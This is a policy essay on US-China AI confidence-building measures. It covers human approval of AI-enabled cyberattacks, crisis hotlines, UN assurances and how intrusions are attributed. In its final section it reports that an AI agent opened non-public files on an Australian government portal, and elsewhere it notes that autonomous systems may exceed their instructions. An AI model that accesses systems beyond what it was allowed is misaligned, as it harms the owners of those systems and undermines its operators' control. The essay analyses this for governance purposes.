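The September accounts differ only in what they call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports a White House claim that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's English texts kept "AI". The difference is probably only branding, but it would become a practical problem if one side later argued that an incident involving an ordinary model wasn't covered by the agreement.

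The November accounts differ in substance, and Bessent himself gave two versions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first version would cover an AI system choosing which military network to break into, but the second might not, since a government could argue that an intrusion is minor, or that it is espionage rather than a military operation. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", because a person who receives a copy of the plan is arguably involved.

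Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Without a definition of "major operation", even an inspector with full access would have no rule to check.

It is also unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, with the two sides comparing how they test advanced models before release. The leaders discussed AI, but neither Xinhua's account nor KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), which covers Trump's description of the trip, mentions a session of the dialogue. The two governments could count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, though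 it would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists.

Trump announced the "joint guardrails" after returning to Washington. In Shenzhen, he had told other Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. This suggests that he would prefer an arrangement with Xi to one in which those leaders had a vote.

The understanding also didn't offer China access to technology in return for any restraint it agreed to in Shenzhen. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

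### Why Lonergan doesn't call it arms control

Lonergan classes the September steps as confidence-building measures. The two governments have promised to talk, but the dialogue and the channel include no means of verification or enforcement. They also would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them. They might still qualify as arms control under Futter's broader definition.

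Talking can be useful when both sides fear an accident. Lonergan mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. A government that received such a report could use a working communication channel to ask questions before acting.

The main precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviet Union from misjudging its actions. In 1987 the two governments agreed to create permanent centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Governments can use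 such a line to send accusations or reassurances, but it can't show whether they are true.

Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that European states exchange under an agreement called the Vienna Document. Lonergan sees some value even in such failures, because a state that suddenly breaks its routine gives its neighbours early warning. Her other concern is that negotiations can become an end in themselves. This seems a real risk for a dialogue whose main published result so far is a promise to hold more talks.

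She doubts that the great powers would accept actual limits on AI, because they can't predict how much military advantage it will bring and the technology changes too quickly for them to feel safe giving anything up. Perry World House considers this obstacle overstated. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could govern capabilities that will take years to settle. This argument is reasonable for nuclear command systems, which governments change cautiously, but less convincing for cyber operations, where a small team can start using a new model as soon as it is released.

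### Human control of consequential cyberattacks

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published recommendations that come closer to a limit. Both had taken part in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

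Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental.

Jiang would rule out AI systems that decide on their own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would add protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. He also wants both countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same term to justify different amounts of autonomy.

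The definition matters a great deal for cyberattacks. In a 32-step attack like the one AISI simulates, a commander could approve each step, approve the whole attack once, or approve a list of targets and let the model choose among them for a month. All three begin with a human decision, but only approving each step keeps a person informed as the attack develops.

A victim can't tell from its own network whether an officer approved an attack, because the traffic looks much the same either way. The evidence is in the attacker's records. The attacker has little reason to produce them, because it would be admitting either to a deliberate attack on its rival's infrastructure, if an officer approved it, or to breaking the agreement, if nobody did. Investigators might sometimes work out what happened from a leak or an insider, but routine verification looks infeasible.

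The rule could be worth having even without verification. Each government has its own reasons not to let software start a war, so it might require human approval, train its officers to expect it and build the requirement into its systems. But the rule wouldn't forbid an attack that a human had approved, so it would protect only against accidents.

A more immediate problem with Jiang's hotline is that Chinese officials may not answer in time. In a Reuters report published by the Straits Times, the China specialist Carla Freeman notes that they refused to take American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days, but automated cyber exchanges could escalate in minutes. The two governments could partly solve this by agreeing in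 advance on a few standard messages, such as "we did not order this and are investigating", which a duty officer could send without asking for permission.

Sisson's proposed rule would protect the United States and China from each other. Either could still launch the same kind of attack on a third country without breaking the rule, unless they extended it to everyone. Extending it would restrict them little if they had no plans to let AI attack third countries unsupervised. Those countries would gain some protection, though they would still have no say in the rule.

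### Assurances endorsed by the Security Council

Cleobury proposes that states give negative AI assurances, which the UN Security Council would endorse. The obvious model is Resolution 984, in which the Council took note of the nuclear powers' promises to non-nuclear states. For cyber operations, an equivalent might be a promise not to use AI to attack the critical infrastructure of any state that accepts agreed limits on its own systems.

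Unlike the US-China arrangements, such a promise would be addressed to the states that hold back. Those states would also have a little more influence over it, because ten of the Security Council's 15 members are elected and a resolution needs nine votes, so the five permanent members can't pass one alone. But most countries are not on the Council at any given time, and any permanent member could still veto a response to a broken promise.

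Endorsement would not necessarily make the promises legally binding. The Council can impose obligations on states, but it does not do so by taking note of a promise.

The nuclear model also fits cyber operations poorly. If a state broke a promise not to use nuclear weapons, everyone would know that someone had used one. A state that used AI to disable a hospital's computers could deny it, and investigators would have to identify the attacker and show that it had used AI. The assurance would be much easier to apply if it covered every cyberattack on such targets, with or without AI.

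Exceptions like those in the nuclear promises would cause further problems. If an AI assurance had an exception for self-defence, a state could justify its own attack by claiming that the victim had attacked first, and other governments might be unable to check the claim.

### An intrusion in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the intrusion.

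The US-China channel would not have helped, since Australia isn't part of it. Governments could have used the UN contact directory to send a message, but the norms might not have required one, because opening files doesn't damage infrastructure and a government that doesn't know about a company's agent isn't knowingly allowing the agent's actions.

Suppose instead that the portal had belonged to the Chinese government and that the channel was working. To decide whether it faced an accident or American espionage, Beijing would have needed answers to several questions:

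| Question | Evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Did this agent open the files? | The portal's access logs, matched with the agent's activity records | China and OpenAI |
| Who was running the agent? | Account details and records of who started the task | OpenAI |
| Did anyone tell it to enter the portal? | Its instructions and the record of each step it took | OpenAI |
| Did the US government order the intrusion or know about it? | Contracts, messages and intelligence | OpenAI and the US government |
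| What happened to the files? | Storage and transfer records, and interviews with staff | OpenAI |

The first two questions concern authorship, and the next two concern intent. Even a complete record of the agent's instructions would only partly settle intent. It could show that nobody had told the agent to enter the portal, but someone could have given it a broad task hoping it would.

OpenAI has at least some of the evidence on every question, so the US government could pass on the company's explanation but couldn't vouch for it without examining the records itself. The company would also have to tell the government about the intrusion. A law requiring AI companies to report such intrusions within three days of discovering them would have removed most of the delay after August. It would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice the intrusion, and governments can't use a hotline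 to report an incident that nobody has found.

The timing of a report affects whether the other side believes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing considers an intrusion equally likely to be deliberate or accidental, and that a government would volunteer a report 5% of the time if it had ordered the intrusion and 60% of the time if one of its companies had caused it by accident. If Washington reports the intrusion before Beijing has noticed, the chance that it was deliberate falls from 50% to about 8%. If Washington claims an accident only after Beijing complains, Beijing learns almost nothing from the claim, because a guilty government would make it too.

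China might still ask for the agent's records, which could reveal how OpenAI trains and tests its models. China would likewise object to handing over the portal's logs, since they would show how its government network is built. A neutral examiner could compare both sets of records and report only whether they match and whether anyone instructed the agent to enter the portal. Neither government has announced plans for such an examiner.
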